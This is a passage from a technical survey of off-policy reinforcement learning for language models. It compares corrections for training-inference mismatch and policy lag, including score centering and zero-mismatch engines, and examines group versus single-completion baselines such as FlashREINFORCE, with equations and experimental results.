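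$$\rho_t = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}}_{\text{training-inference mismatch}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}}_{\text{policy lag}}$$

*Stale but Stable* (2026) makes the same split with logarithms and notes that the mismatch factor can differ from 1 even when the weights are identical. The lag an engineer sets therefore does not determine how far off-policy the samples are.

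Training software limits extreme ratios in several ways. Truncation caps the ratio, so the token still contributes to the update but with limited weight. PPO's clipping drops tokens that have moved too far in the favoured direction. Masking drops any token whose ratio, or a related measure, crosses a threshold. Some methods, such as FlashREINFORCE, discard whole completions. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) lists more than a dozen methods that drop tokens in one of these ways. All of these approaches reduce variance but add some bias.

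The Qwen team compared such stabilisers using a finetuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B and 4,096 mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards. It trained the model with REINFORCE, using a group-mean baseline and per-token ratios truncated at 5. To make the mismatch large, the team ran the sampling engine at 8-bit precision and the training engine at 16-bit. Each update used 1,024 completions of up to 32,768 tokens each.

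In some runs the team added clipping to the policy-lag factor only. Clipping dropped tokens with a positive advantage whose probability had risen by more than 27 percent, and tokens with a negative advantage whose probability had fallen by more than 20 percent. In other runs the team added routing replay, which makes the training engine reuse a recorded choice of experts. There are two versions: R2 replays the choice that the training engine made with the old weights, and R3 replays the choice that the sampling engine made.

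| Updates per batch | Best recipe | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (on-policy) | Ratios only | Without ratios, rapid collapse; with R3, no gain |
| 2 | Ratios, clipping and R2 | Without clipping or replay, early collapse |
| 4 or 8 | Ratios, clipping and R3 | With R2 in place of R3, training eventually becomes unstable |

In on-policy training, plain REINFORCE with a correction for the mismatch was the most stable method. Dividing by completion length kept the run stable but lowered accuracy. Replay reduced the mismatch but didn't help, probably because forcing a choice of experts changes the policy being updated. In off-policy training, the benefit of replay outweighed this distortion.

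These experiments used hundreds of thousands of GPU hours and are strong evidence about this set-up. They support the first-order argument less directly, because any explanation based on the gap between the policies also predicts that closing it will help. All the stable runs reached similar peak accuracy, which shows that stability mattered more than the exact recipe.

### Runs without any mismatch

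A correction such as truncation changes the update as well as the mismatch, so preventing a collapse this way doesn't prove that the mismatch caused it. A cleaner test is to remove the mismatch. The zero-mismatch study did this with VeXact, a sampling engine that performs the same operations as the training software in the same order, so both compute the same probability for every token, down to the last bit. The study used REINFORCE for its main test because clipping might have hidden the effect.

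The collapsed run described above used vLLM as its sampling engine. With VeXact instead, the same model kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME accuracy of 53 percent. A dense model (one without experts) with 1.7 billion weights showed the same contrast. Only the sampling engine changed, so this is the best evidence that rounding differences alone can make a run collapse. It does not show that they cause most collapses, and the vLLM runs used no correction, whereas many real systems use at least truncation.

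GRPO failed with vLLM too. Its ratio uses the old probability of each token, which training software either recomputes in the training engine or takes from the sampling engine's record. With VeXact, the 1.7-billion-weight model's training reward stayed at about 0.93. With vLLM and recomputed probabilities, which leave the mismatch out of the ratio, the reward fell to about 0.40, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after about 1,665 steps. With vLLM and recorded probabilities, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. VeXact also did better in runs with two other random seeds, a second dataset and a Llama model.

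The failure with recorded probabilities is harder to explain, because the ratio does include the mismatch in that case. The study suggests that the optimizer improves the model as the training engine computes it, and that some of the improvement disappears when the sampling engine runs the same weights. In the first ten steps of a run on GSM8K, the probability of 17.3 percent of the tokens moved in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantage, compared with none under VeXact. Many of these changes may have been no larger than a rounding error, so the percentage is a poor measure of the harm they did. Truncating each token's ratio and also discarding completions with a large total mismatch brought the vLLM runs close to the VeXact result, but choosing the thresholds was largely guesswork without a matched run to compare against.

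Mismatch can also do harm by causing safeguards such as clipping to discard tokens. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) describes a run in which the company Fireworks trained the model GLM-5.2. Clipping discarded about 45 percent of the tokens, and the reward collapsed around step 20. With bitwise-aligned engines, clipping discarded no tokens and the run was stable.

The VeXact runs had little or no policy lag, whereas REINFORCE Zero, a system from NVIDIA Research and the company Inferact, combines aligned engines with asynchronous training. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect of lag changes smoothly as the weights move and importance ratios can control it, while the effect of mismatched arithmetic fluctuates and persists despite the ratios. With aligned engines, the system doesn't need to clip the per-token ratios or reject samples.

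REINFORCE Zero trained stably for 20,000 updates, far longer than the other runs in this comparison. It used lags of 2 and 8 for mathematics and still learned at a lag of 64 on tasks with tools. It completed training steps 2.40 times as fast as synchronous training with the same aligned engines, so this speedup comes from asynchrony alone. Aligning the engines reduced sampling speed by 8.7 percent in an earlier test on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

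Per-token ratios don't correct the continuation error, and the algebra example shows how that error could distort an update at a lag of 64. The result suggests that in practice the policy changed slowly enough for the error to be tolerable. It is less clear whether this holds on tasks where an early choice changes everything that follows.

### Drift: how a constant reward moves the weights

In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, Marek and Ryabinin (2026) explain why such small differences can do so much damage. Suppose that every completion earns a reward of 1. There is nothing to learn, and on-policy the average update is zero because the average score is zero. But that average is over the policy's own choices. If a token comes from μ and its score from π, the average is:

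$$\bar{s} = \sum_v \mu_v\, \nabla \log \pi_v$$

Here v runs over the vocabulary and all probabilities are for the next token after a given prefix. This sum is generally not zero when μ and π differ. The rule that the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance then splits the average update in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[\,R\, s\,] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\mu[R]\; \bar{s}}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\text{Cov}_\mu(R, s)}_{\text{signal}}$$

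Only the covariance depends on which tokens led to which rewards. The drift moves the policy toward the sampling engine's probabilities, exactly as supervised finetuning on that engine's output would.

In the earlier example, the training engine gives completions A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose the sampling engine always computes A's logit 0.08 too high, which makes its probabilities 0.52, 0.288 and 0.192. By the softmax formula, the average score is the sampling probabilities minus the training probabilities, or (0.02, −0.012, −0.008). A constant reward of 1 therefore makes A slightly more likely at every update.

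The policy never catches up with the sampler, because after each update the system copies the new weights to the sampling engine, which again computes A's logit 0.08 too high. At a learning rate of 1, about 110 updates raise A's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, although no completion is better than any other. If the sampler were a fixed model, A's probability would stop rising once the policy matched it. Supervised finetuning has a fixed target, which is why it can use text from a completely different model without becoming unstable, whereas reinforcement learning can fail because of rounding.

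Subtracting the group mean reduces the drift but does not remove it. The advantages in a group sum to zero, but the expected advantage after a particular prefix is usually not zero. It is positive after a promising start to a solution, so the update pulls the policy toward the sampler, and negative after a mistake, so the update pushes the policy away. This happens whether or not the next token affects the outcome.

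Score centering subtracts the average score from the score itself:

$$\tilde{s} = s - \bar{s}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_\mu[\,R\,\tilde{s}\,] = \text{Cov}_\mu(R, s)$$

In the example, now with a reward of 1 for A and 0 for the others, the uncorrected average update is (0.260, −0.156, −0.104). Centering changes it to (0.2496, −0.1498, −0.0998), almost exactly the true gradient of (0.25, −0.15, −0.10). A small error remains because the covariance is still averaged over the sampler's distribution.

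An untruncated importance ratio also removes the drift, because weighting μ by π/μ gives π, under which the average score is zero. Truncating the ratio brings some of the drift back. The centering term does not depend on which token the sampler drew, so it needs no truncation. Computing it exactly would require the sampler's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position, about 20 terabytes for 1,024 completions of 32,000 tokens. Marek and Ryabinin store only the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens and fill in the rest from the training engine. This matched the exact version in their tests and added less than 1 percent to the running time.

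They compared corrections on the same objective, REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline. Their small-scale tests trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value. They created mismatch by adding fixed random noise to the sampler's weights. Truncated ratios kept training stable at the lowest noise level, but training failed after about 180 and 40 steps at the two higher levels. At the highest level, only runs with score centering remained stable, with or without ratios. They then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with increasingly coarse arithmetic in the sampler. The table shows accuracy on the training problems.

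| Sampler precision | No correction | Truncated ratios | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point | 58% | About the same | About the same |
| As above, with a 4-bit cache | Collapse within 200 steps | 51% | 52% |
| 8-bit integers, with a 4-bit cache | Below 5% | 12% | 30% |

The cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens. Score centering had a clear advantage only in the last row, where the arithmetic is much coarser than in most real systems. Marek and Ryabinin chose such severe conditions because milder mismatch would have taken too long to show a difference. They assume that a long run with mild mismatch fails the same way as a short run with severe mismatch. That fits their finding that runs collapse earlier with more noise, but they did not test the assumption on long runs.

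Under policy lag, when the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, score centering worked best when combined with truncated or masked ratios. Centering removes the drift, but the signal still reflects the old policy's choices and continuations. Bai and colleagues found that centering could fail when the policy moved far from the sampler, especially in tasks where an action changes the policy's next input. They added a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the sampler instead of to a frozen reference model. Combining this penalty with truncated ratios gave the best final results on all six of their multi-step tasks. The combination scored 14.3 percent higher than score centering on AppWorld, where the policy operates simulated apps, and 9.9 times as high as the strongest other method on the game BabyAI.

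### Learning from a fixed set of old completions

Some systems deliberately reuse old completions for many updates, because generating text takes a lot of compute. The most extreme case is training on a fixed set of completions throughout. Marek and Ryabinin found that such offline runs were stable only when no reward was negative, whereas online runs with mismatch were least stable under that condition.

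Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues explain the offline failure in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025). With a reward of 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, REINFORCE without ratios maximizes the log-probability of the correct answers minus that of the wrong ones. As with repeated steps on a single batch, this difference can grow without limit as the wrong answers become less likely, and the updates eventually damage the model. This can't happen on-policy, because a completion that has become rare no longer appears in the samples.

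Their method, TOPR, treats the two kinds of answer differently:

$$\text{weight of } y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the reward is positive} \\ \min\left(\dfrac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},\, 1\right) & \text{if the reward is negative} \end{cases}$$

Correct answers count fully, as in supervised finetuning, even if the current policy gives them low probability. Wrong answers count less as their probability under the policy falls. The ratio is computed over the whole completion, but capping it at 1 keeps it from exploding.

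Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on GSM8K with 16 stored solutions per problem. REINFORCE without importance ratios improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its answers lacked the required closing phrase. PPO stopped improving because most completions had moved outside its clipping range, while TOPR kept improving. Uncapped ratios did as well as TOPR under the default settings, but only because the software limited the size of each gradient. With a much looser limit and 60 percent wrong answers in the data, uncapped ratios left the model worse than it started, while TOPR still improved it. The completions had at most 512 tokens, and longer ones would have made uncapped ratios even more erratic.

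In this setting the baseline has a different job. Subtracting a baseline c from rewards of 1 and −1 gives correct answers a weight of 1 − c and wrong ones a weight of 1 + c. If a share p of the data is correct, the effective share becomes:

$$\tilde{p} = \frac{p\,(1-c)}{p\,(1-c) + (1-p)(1+c)}$$

With p at 0.5, a baseline of 0.7 reduces the effective share to 15 percent. Using the mean reward, 2p − 1, as the baseline always makes it 50 percent. Le Roux and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at an effective share of 10 to 20 percent on both GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset, whether the stored data was 10 or 50 percent correct, so the mean, the usual baseline, was not the best choice. Choosing which data to train on worked slightly better than adjusting the baseline. In a multi-round test on GSM8K, keeping one correct answer per problem and filling the batch with wrong ones gave 79.6 percent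 accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for random selection.

The baseline can do this through the term that score centering removes. Off-policy, subtracting c adds −c times the average score to the update, which pulls the policy toward the old one if c is negative and pushes it away if c is positive. With exact centering, a constant baseline no longer affects the average update. Le Roux and colleagues tune this pull, while Marek and Ryabinin treat it as an error to cancel. Both views can be right, because a pull toward a fixed set of samples is a stable form of regularization, while a pull toward a sampler that copies the policy's own weights reinforces itself.

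Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, question whether REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline needs on-policy samples in the first place. They start from a policy that maximizes the reward minus τ times its KL divergence from the current policy π_k. The best such policy multiplies the probability of each completion by a factor proportional to exp(r/τ). For any two completions of the same prompt, it must therefore satisfy:

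$$r_1 - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_k(y_1)} = r_2 - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_k(y_2)}$$

We can find this policy by minimizing the squared difference between the two sides, summed over all pairs in a group. At the start π equals π_k, so the logarithms are zero and the gradient of each squared difference is proportional to (r₁ − r₂)(s₁ − s₂). Summing over the pairs weights each completion in proportion to its reward minus the group mean, so one gradient step on this loss is exactly the REINFORCE update. The derivation doesn't assume the completions came from π_k.

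This makes a REINFORCE step on old data reasonable but does not guarantee that repeated steps reach the best policy. Suppose three completions have rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and a fixed old policy samples them 10, 60 and 30 percent of the time. The mean reward is 0.58. In the simple softmax policy, the average updates to the three logits are 0.042, 0.132 and −0.174, and they stay the same as the new policy changes. The second completion's logit grows fastest, so the policy converges on the second-best answer because the old policy sampled it more often. On-policy sampling would correct this, because each completion's share of the data would change with the policy.

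Yao, Chen and colleagues recommend limiting how far each update moves the policy and choosing the training data deliberately. They conclude that clipping matters much more than the importance ratio in GRPO, because clipping limits how far the policy moves. They also conclude that a much wider clipping range than usual often speeds up training without making it unstable.

### Where the diagnoses conflict

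That conclusion seems to contradict the Qwen team's results, in which on-policy runs collapsed quickly without the ratio. But the ratio in those runs corrected only for mismatched arithmetic, which clipping was never meant to handle. GRPO's original ratio corrects for policy lag but not for the mismatch. Marek and Ryabinin's tests support this distinction. PPO and DAPO, which both clip, survived a sampler up to 64 steps old but collapsed when the sampler used coarse arithmetic.

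The disagreement about clipping is harder to resolve. The Qwen team found it essential as soon as a batch was used for more than one update, but REINFORCE Zero runs at much greater lags without it. The obvious difference is that REINFORCE Zero's engines match, while the Qwen team had an 8-bit sampler and a 16-bit trainer. With matching engines, extreme ratios may be rare enough to need no limit. Differences in model, learning rate and task could also play a part, and nobody has repeated the Qwen team's off-policy runs with matching engines to settle the question. *Stable Asynchrony* gives another reason to doubt clipping, as it found that neither clipping nor masking was robust at high lag. Its method controls the variance of the updates and was stable with samples up to 128 steps old.

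Without any correction, Qwen3-30B-A3B with an 8-bit sampler collapsed rapidly in the Qwen team's experiments but trained stably for 800 steps in Marek and Ryabinin's. The most likely reason is completion length, because the Qwen team allowed 32,768 tokens per completion and Marek and Ryabinin used short ones, though the starting models and data also differed. An engineer therefore can't assume that a level of mismatch that was harmless with short completions will be safe with long ones.

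Researchers disagree about whether to correct the mismatch or eliminate it. Marek and Ryabinin argue that eliminating it completely is impractical because it would slow sampling too much. Two months later, Shen and colleagues reported an 8.7 percent loss of speed on one large model. With a slowdown that small, aligned engines are the better choice for a long run, since they remove the cause and leave no thresholds to tune. A team that samples at low precision to save money can't match the engines without also training at that precision. For such a team, score centering combined with truncated ratios has the best evidence.

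## Controlled tests with checkable task rewards

Even with a stable run, an engineer has to decide how to divide completions among problems. With 128 completions per update, the policy can attempt 128 problems once each or 32 problems four times each. Repeated attempts give every problem its own baseline. Single attempts cover more problems and don't have to wait for the rest of a group, which is a real advantage when the policy uses tools and some attempts take much longer than others.

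### Many prompts once or few prompts many times

Suppose that an update averages over N completions, with G completions per prompt and the same fixed baseline throughout. The noise in the gradient then has two sources. Prompts differ in their true gradients, with variance V_between, and completions of the same prompt differ from one another, with average variance V_within:

$$\text{Var}(\hat g) = \frac{G\,V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}}{N}$$

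With the same baseline, one completion per prompt always gives the least noise. Groups reduce noise only if their own baseline lowers V_within by more than the noise added by repeating prompts, which depends on how much the prompts differ in difficulty. In the earlier example with success rates of 90 and 10 percent, using the batch mean as a shared baseline gave a mean squared advantage of 0.25. A leave-one-out baseline in groups of four reduces it to 0.12. If success rates are spread evenly between 20 and 80 percent, the batch mean still gives 0.25, but the leave-one-out baseline gives 0.29.

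Completions are also wasted when all those in a group receive the same reward. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) reports that this happened in 430 of 902 groups, or 47.7 percent, in a GRPO run on mathematics with a 4-billion-weight model. The run's short limit of 1,024 tokens probably raised the figure, since 41.6 percent of training completions reached it and a truncated answer usually fails.

In *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning*, Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured what groups of completions add to a very simple method. This method used one completion per prompt, 32 prompts per update and the raw reward of 0 or 1 without a baseline, but kept PPO's clipping and a weak KL penalty. They trained three small instruction-tuned models on GSM8K and on the harder MATH dataset. The table shows test accuracy before and after training.

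| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0% → 45% | 22% → 27% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 2% → 46% | 9% → 27% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 0% → 60% | 19% → 19% |

All three models started near zero on GSM8K but already solved 9 to 22 percent of the harder problems in MATH, so they could probably do much of the GSM8K arithmetic and lacked only the required answer format. The large GSM8K gains are therefore weaker evidence that the models learned to reason than the MATH gains, which range from zero to 18 points.

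Xie and colleagues then added GRPO's advantage. They generated eight completions per prompt but trained only on the first, using the other seven only to compute its advantage. Test accuracy rose by 0 to 10 points, depending on the model and dataset. Going from one completion per prompt to 64 added 4 to 17 points but required 64 times as much sampling. The extra completions therefore seem to matter at least as much as the baseline they provide.

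A carefully designed critic can also replace the group. With one completion per prompt, the critic method in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) matched or exceeded a group baseline. It is harder to tell whether one completion per prompt is enough without a critic, in long runs and with old samples.

### How FlashREINFORCE works

NVIDIA's FlashREINFORCE uses one completion per prompt and the batch mean as its baseline. Its update is:

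$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i A_i\, m_i\, u_i, \qquad u_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_t s_{i,t}\, \rho_{i,t}$$

Here B is the number of completions in the batch, Aᵢ is completion i's reward minus the batch mean, and Tᵢ is the completion's length in tokens. The vector uᵢ averages the scores s of the completion's tokens, each multiplied by its importance ratio ρ. Because uᵢ is an average, a long completion gets no more total weight than a short one. The factor mᵢ is 1 if the completion passes a filter and 0 otherwise.

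The filter measures how far the policy has moved since it wrote the completion. For each token, let p be the probability when it was sampled and q the probability now. The filter treats the choice as one between this token and everything else, and computes the KL divergence between the old and new choices:

$$d = p \log \frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \log \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The filter drops a completion if the average of d over its tokens exceeds a threshold δ. *FlashREINFORCE* sets δ between 0.001 and 0.01 in its experiments. A fall in a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.4 gives a d of 0.020, whereas a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 gives only 0.003, even though the probability doubles. The filter therefore reacts to how much probability has moved, while a limit on the importance ratio would react more strongly to the rare token. The filter can't detect probability moving among tokens that the sampler did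 not draw. In one mathematics run with δ at 0.003, it rejected 0.13 percent of completions.

### The matched test and the 6,000-update run

To test whether dropping groups lowers accuracy, *FlashREINFORCE* compares two runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The first run sampled one completion for each of 128 prompts and subtracted the batch mean. The second sampled four completions for each of 32 prompts and subtracted the group mean. The runs were otherwise the same, including the filter, the importance ratios, the averaging within completions, the learning rate and a policy lag of about 4.

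The two runs learned at about the same pace for nearly 4,000 updates. Over 30 paired evaluations on the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025, the batch-mean run led by an average of 0.43 percentage points. In the seven evaluations after update 3,000, the group-mean run led by an average of 0.22 points. Accuracy typically changed by about 0.8 points from one evaluation to the next, so neither lead means much.

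The choice of problems favoured the batch mean, however. The model initially solved each of the 1,460 training problems between 20 and 80 percent of the time, a range in which groups of four don't clearly reduce noise compared with the batch mean. A dataset mixing very easy and very hard problems would have been a harder test for a shared baseline. Each method was also run only once, so the comparison can't rule out a modest difference between them.

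The batch-mean run continued to 6,000 updates, and its AIME accuracy rose from 21.7 to 33.7 percent. By then the policy had attempted each training problem more than 500 times on average, yet it was still improving on competition problems outside the training set. The final score was the highest of seven evaluations after update 5,000, which averaged 32.1 percent. A run without the filter averaged 30.2 percent over the same period and had stopped improving after about 4,000 updates. An experiment of ordinary length would probably not have shown the filter's benefit.

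### Mathematics with a Python tool

The gaps were larger when the policy could run Python code while solving a problem. Both methods generated 128 completions per update. The table gives accuracy in percent and the average number of tool calls per completion, after 600 updates for the 7-billion-weight model and 800 for the 30-billion-weight one.

| | Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B, FlashREINFORCE | Qwen3-30B, GRPO | Qwen3-30B, FlashREINFORCE |
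|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 51.2 | 60.6 | 93.8 | 95.6 |
| Minerva | 32.3 | 28.8 | 40.4 | 44.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.5 | 21.7 | 46.7 | 60.8 |
| Mean | 30.3 | 37.0 | 60.3 | 67.1 |
| Tool calls | 0.00 | 3.25 | 1.19 | 1.94 |

The smaller model stopped calling the tool within about 200 updates of GRPO training. The larger model did better with FlashREINFORCE than with GRPO, even though FlashREINFORCE trained on samples about eight updates old and GRPO on samples about one update old.

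These results show that a single-completion method can keep a policy using tools in a setting where GRPO fails, but they don't show that groups caused the failure, because the GRPO runs also divided by the group's standard deviation, used PPO's clipping and lacked the filter. The mathematics test included a group-mean run with FlashREINFORCE's loss, and the same control here would have separated these causes. GRPO's accuracy on the larger model also fell sharply twice before recovering, which suggests that instability explains at least part of the gap.

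### Why the details of the loss matter

FlashREINFORCE's averaging within completions is controversial, because Dr. GRPO removed the same division by length to stop long wrong answers from getting off lightly. The usual alternative adds up the loss over every token in the batch and divides by the total number of tokens. Long completions then count for more. The weights of all the tokens no longer sum to zero, even though the advantages do:

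$$\frac{\sum_i A_i T_i}{\sum_j T_j} = \frac{\text{Cov}(R, T)}{\bar T}$$

The right-hand side is the covariance of reward and length, divided by the mean length. For example, suppose a batch has two correct answers of 1,000 tokens each and two wrong ones of 3,000 each. The mean reward is 0.5, so the advantage is 0.5 for each correct answer and −0.5 for each wrong one. Averaging over tokens gives the correct answers a total weight of 0.125 and the wrong ones −0.375, for a net weight of −0.25. Averaging within each completion first gives them 0.25 and −0.25, for a net weight of zero.

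*FlashREINFORCE* compared token averaging with averaging within completions by continuing a tool-use run from update 900 with each method. After about 150 more updates with token averaging, the mean length had grown from 2,573 to 3,947 tokens, and 45.3 percent of completions hit the length limit, up from 18.8 percent. The reward fell only from 0.430 to 0.403, so someone watching the reward alone would have noticed little. With averaging within completions, the mean length stayed near 2,500 tokens and the reward rose slightly.

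This result is hard to reconcile with the theory. REINFORCE's derivation sums the score over all tokens, so token averaging gives completions the correct relative weights. On-policy, surplus negative weight should cancel out on average because the average score is zero. But a single update is a finite step on a finite sample, and lowering the probability of the sampled tokens moves probability to tokens the policy would rarely produce. That could make its answers longer and less coherent, but nobody has shown that this happened.

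The disagreement with Dr. GRPO may be due to the choice of baseline. Under a group mean, advantages sum to zero within each prompt, so an imbalance arises only if right and wrong answers to the same prompt differ in length. An imbalance also arises under a batch mean when harder prompts produce longer answers, which is common in mathematics. Completions became shorter in the 6,000-update run, so the ever longer wrong answers that Dr. GRPO warns about did not appear.

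Filtering single tokens instead of whole completions was worse still. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy on AMC 2023 reached 51.9 percent and then fell to 26.3 percent by update 1,237, while the training reward dropped from 0.18 to 0.01. The run that filtered whole completions was stable for 2,160 updates. *FlashREINFORCE* explains that a token dropped from the loss stays in the completion. If an old policy generated a token that the current policy would be unlikely to generate, every later token is still conditioned on it and still contributes to the update.

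The comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because both filters used a threshold of 0.001. An average over thousands of tokens can stay below that threshold even if some tokens are far above it. A filter that applies the same threshold to single tokens removes all of those high-valued tokens, which tend to be the uncertain choices from which the policy has the most to learn. A looser token filter might have worked.

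### What failed completions contribute

The simple method of Xie and colleagues had no baseline, so it learned only from successes, yet it improved accuracy in five of six cases. In FlashREINFORCE's tool-use test, however, removing the failures cut mean accuracy after 700 updates to 9.8 percent, compared with 36.2 percent for the full method, and the policy had stopped using the tool by then.

A likely explanation is that the policy could sometimes get the right answer without the tool. Each such success makes the policy more likely to skip the tool. If failures carry no penalty, nothing counteracts this on problems the policy can't solve without it. For each failed completion, a related experiment in *FlashREINFORCE* included in the loss only the tokens where the policy had been least certain.

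| Share of tokens kept in failures | Best mean accuracy | Tool calls, updates 601–700 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37.0% | 3.30 |
| 90% | 39.4% | 3.72 |
| 20% | 32.2% | 0.03 |
| None | 13.1% | 0.00 |

Penalizing failures kept the policy using the tool, and exempting the 10 percent of tokens it was most confident about helped a little. Those tokens are often routine and correct, but a penalty on the entire completion applies to them too.

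Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Groups in Critic-Free RLVR*, argue that the real function of a group is to prevent such false penalties. If a correct step appears in both a successful and a failed attempt at the same problem, the reward from the first offsets the penalty from the second. With only one attempt per problem, nothing offsets the penalty. Their remedy, negative token filtering, exempts high-probability tokens in failed completions from the penalty.

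With this filter, training on single completions nearly matched GRPO with groups of 16 on five mathematics benchmarks, averaging 35.3 percent against 36.3. It did much better in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, with success rates of 90.5 percent in familiar settings and 86.3 percent in new ones, against 78.6 and 76.8 percent for GRPO. *FlashREINFORCE* reprints these scores and reports higher ones of its own, obtained without any token filter. They are 38.0 percent on mathematics, with half as many completions, and 98.3 and 96.5 percent in ALFWorld.

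FlashREINFORCE's lead in mathematics comes entirely from OlympiadBench, where it scored 34.5 percent and GRPO scored 24.9. Across the other four benchmarks, GRPO averaged 39.1 percent and FlashREINFORCE 38.8. The two teams trained and tested with different software, so a difference in how they graded answers could account for much of the OlympiadBench gap. Grading is less likely to explain the ALFWorld gap, because the game's own rules determine whether the policy has succeeded. FlashREINFORCE's results suggest that token filtering is useful but not essential when training on single completions.

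### How opposite signals cancel

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, looked for this offsetting effect inside GRPO's updates by recording every token's probability before and after an update. Nearly half of the probabilities moved against the sign of the token's advantage, and the proportions of rising and falling tokens were almost the same in successful and failed completions. The pattern largely disappeared when they trained on successes alone. This points to an interaction between successes and failures rather than to mismatched engines, which can also move probabilities the wrong way.

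The interaction follows from the fact that all tokens share the same weights. If gⱼ is the score of token j, a small step of size η on a batch of N tokens changes its log-probability by approximately:

$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\Big(A_j \|g_j\|^2 + \sum_{k \neq j} A_k \langle g_j, g_k \rangle\Big)$$

The first term is the token's own reward or penalty. The sum is the effect of all the other tokens, each weighted by how closely its score aligns with gⱼ. For the last layer of the network, that alignment is the similarity of the two contexts multiplied by a factor that depends on the predictions. When both positions contain the same token, with probabilities p and p′, the factor is (1 − p)(1 − p′), which is 0.49 if both probabilities are 0.3 and 0.01 if both are 0.9. For two different tokens it is usually close to zero. Strong interactions therefore occur mainly between repeated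 uses of a token the policy was unsure about.

Cheng and colleagues checked this by leaving selected tokens out of the loss. When they left out random tokens, the probability of a given target token fell about half the time, as expected by chance. When they left out uncertain occurrences of the target token itself, its probability fell about 75 percent of the time.

Suppose two of four attempts at a problem succeed. GRPO then gives each success an advantage of 1 and each failure an advantage of −1. A phrase in all four attempts gets a net signal of zero. A substitution in both successes and one failure gets 1, and an error in only one failure gets −1. Although each completion has only one reward, the combined signal from the batch can still distinguish the steps that go with success.

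The evidence fits this account. Training on successes alone mostly raised the probability of formatting and template tokens, while GRPO shifted the emphasis to words that connect steps of reasoning. Cheng and colleagues also estimated the value of individual tokens by generating many continuations from them. Tokens whose probability GRPO had raised led to correct answers more often than tokens whose probability it had lowered, in both successful and failed completions. Keeping all the attempts at a problem in the same update, and balancing successes against failures, improved training at several model sizes.

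The cancellation requires only that advantages sum to zero and that tokens appear in similar contexts. A formatting phrase recurs across different problems, so a batch mean can cancel it too. A step specific to one problem has no match elsewhere in the batch, and groups should handle such steps better. Yet single attempts did as well as groups of four in the matched test. Either the benefit of groups was small there, or single attempts made up for it by covering more problems.

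Cancellation can also be incomplete. According to *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, GRPO sometimes barely raises the likelihood of correct completions, or even lowers it, because it penalizes every token of a wrong answer equally. In *Token Hidden Reward*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that a small share of tokens accounts for most of the effect on correct answers. Training with GRPO on those tokens alone gave about the same accuracy as training on all tokens.

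### Training on only successes or only failures

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on mathematics using either only failed attempts or only successful ones. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Training only on failures improved pass@k at every k up to 256, and often matched or beat PPO and GRPO. Training only on successes improved pass@1 but lowered pass@k at large k because the policy's answers became less varied.

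The softmax formula shows why training on failures alone can be enough. In the example with completions A, B and C, the score of the wrong completion B is (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2). Penalizing B reverses the signs to (0.5, −0.7, 0.2), which raises the logits of A and C in proportion to their current probabilities. The policy therefore shifts toward the alternatives that were already most likely. Rewarding a success draws probability away from every alternative, including other correct answers.

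Penalizing wrong answers makes a model fall back on its other ideas, which helps only if some of them are good. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) compares learning only from successes with learning only from failures, on tasks of different difficulty for the model. Where the model was already strong, either alone recovered most of the gain from DAPO. On logic problems where it was weak, learning from successes was consistently better. Xu and Fang (2026) give a general reason to doubt penalties: there are so many ways to be wrong that ruling out a few gives little guidance.

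Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that RAFT, which trains only on correct completions when rewards are right-or-wrong, was competitive with GRPO and PPO. They traced GRPO's main advantage to its ignoring prompts on which every attempt fails, rather than to its reward normalization. Their own method, Reinforce-Rej, ignores prompts on which the attempts are either all wrong or all correct, which made training more stable and kept the policy closer to its starting point for the same gain.

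A batch mean doesn't exclude such prompts, so it penalizes failures on impossible problems like any others. The choice of problems in FlashREINFORCE's matched test largely avoided this issue. But its tool-use run with a 30-billion-weight model was also stable, even though the run's pool of about 7,500 problems presumably included some that the policy could not solve. Penalizing failures on impossible problems is therefore not always harmful, at least when the rest of the batch contains enough successes.

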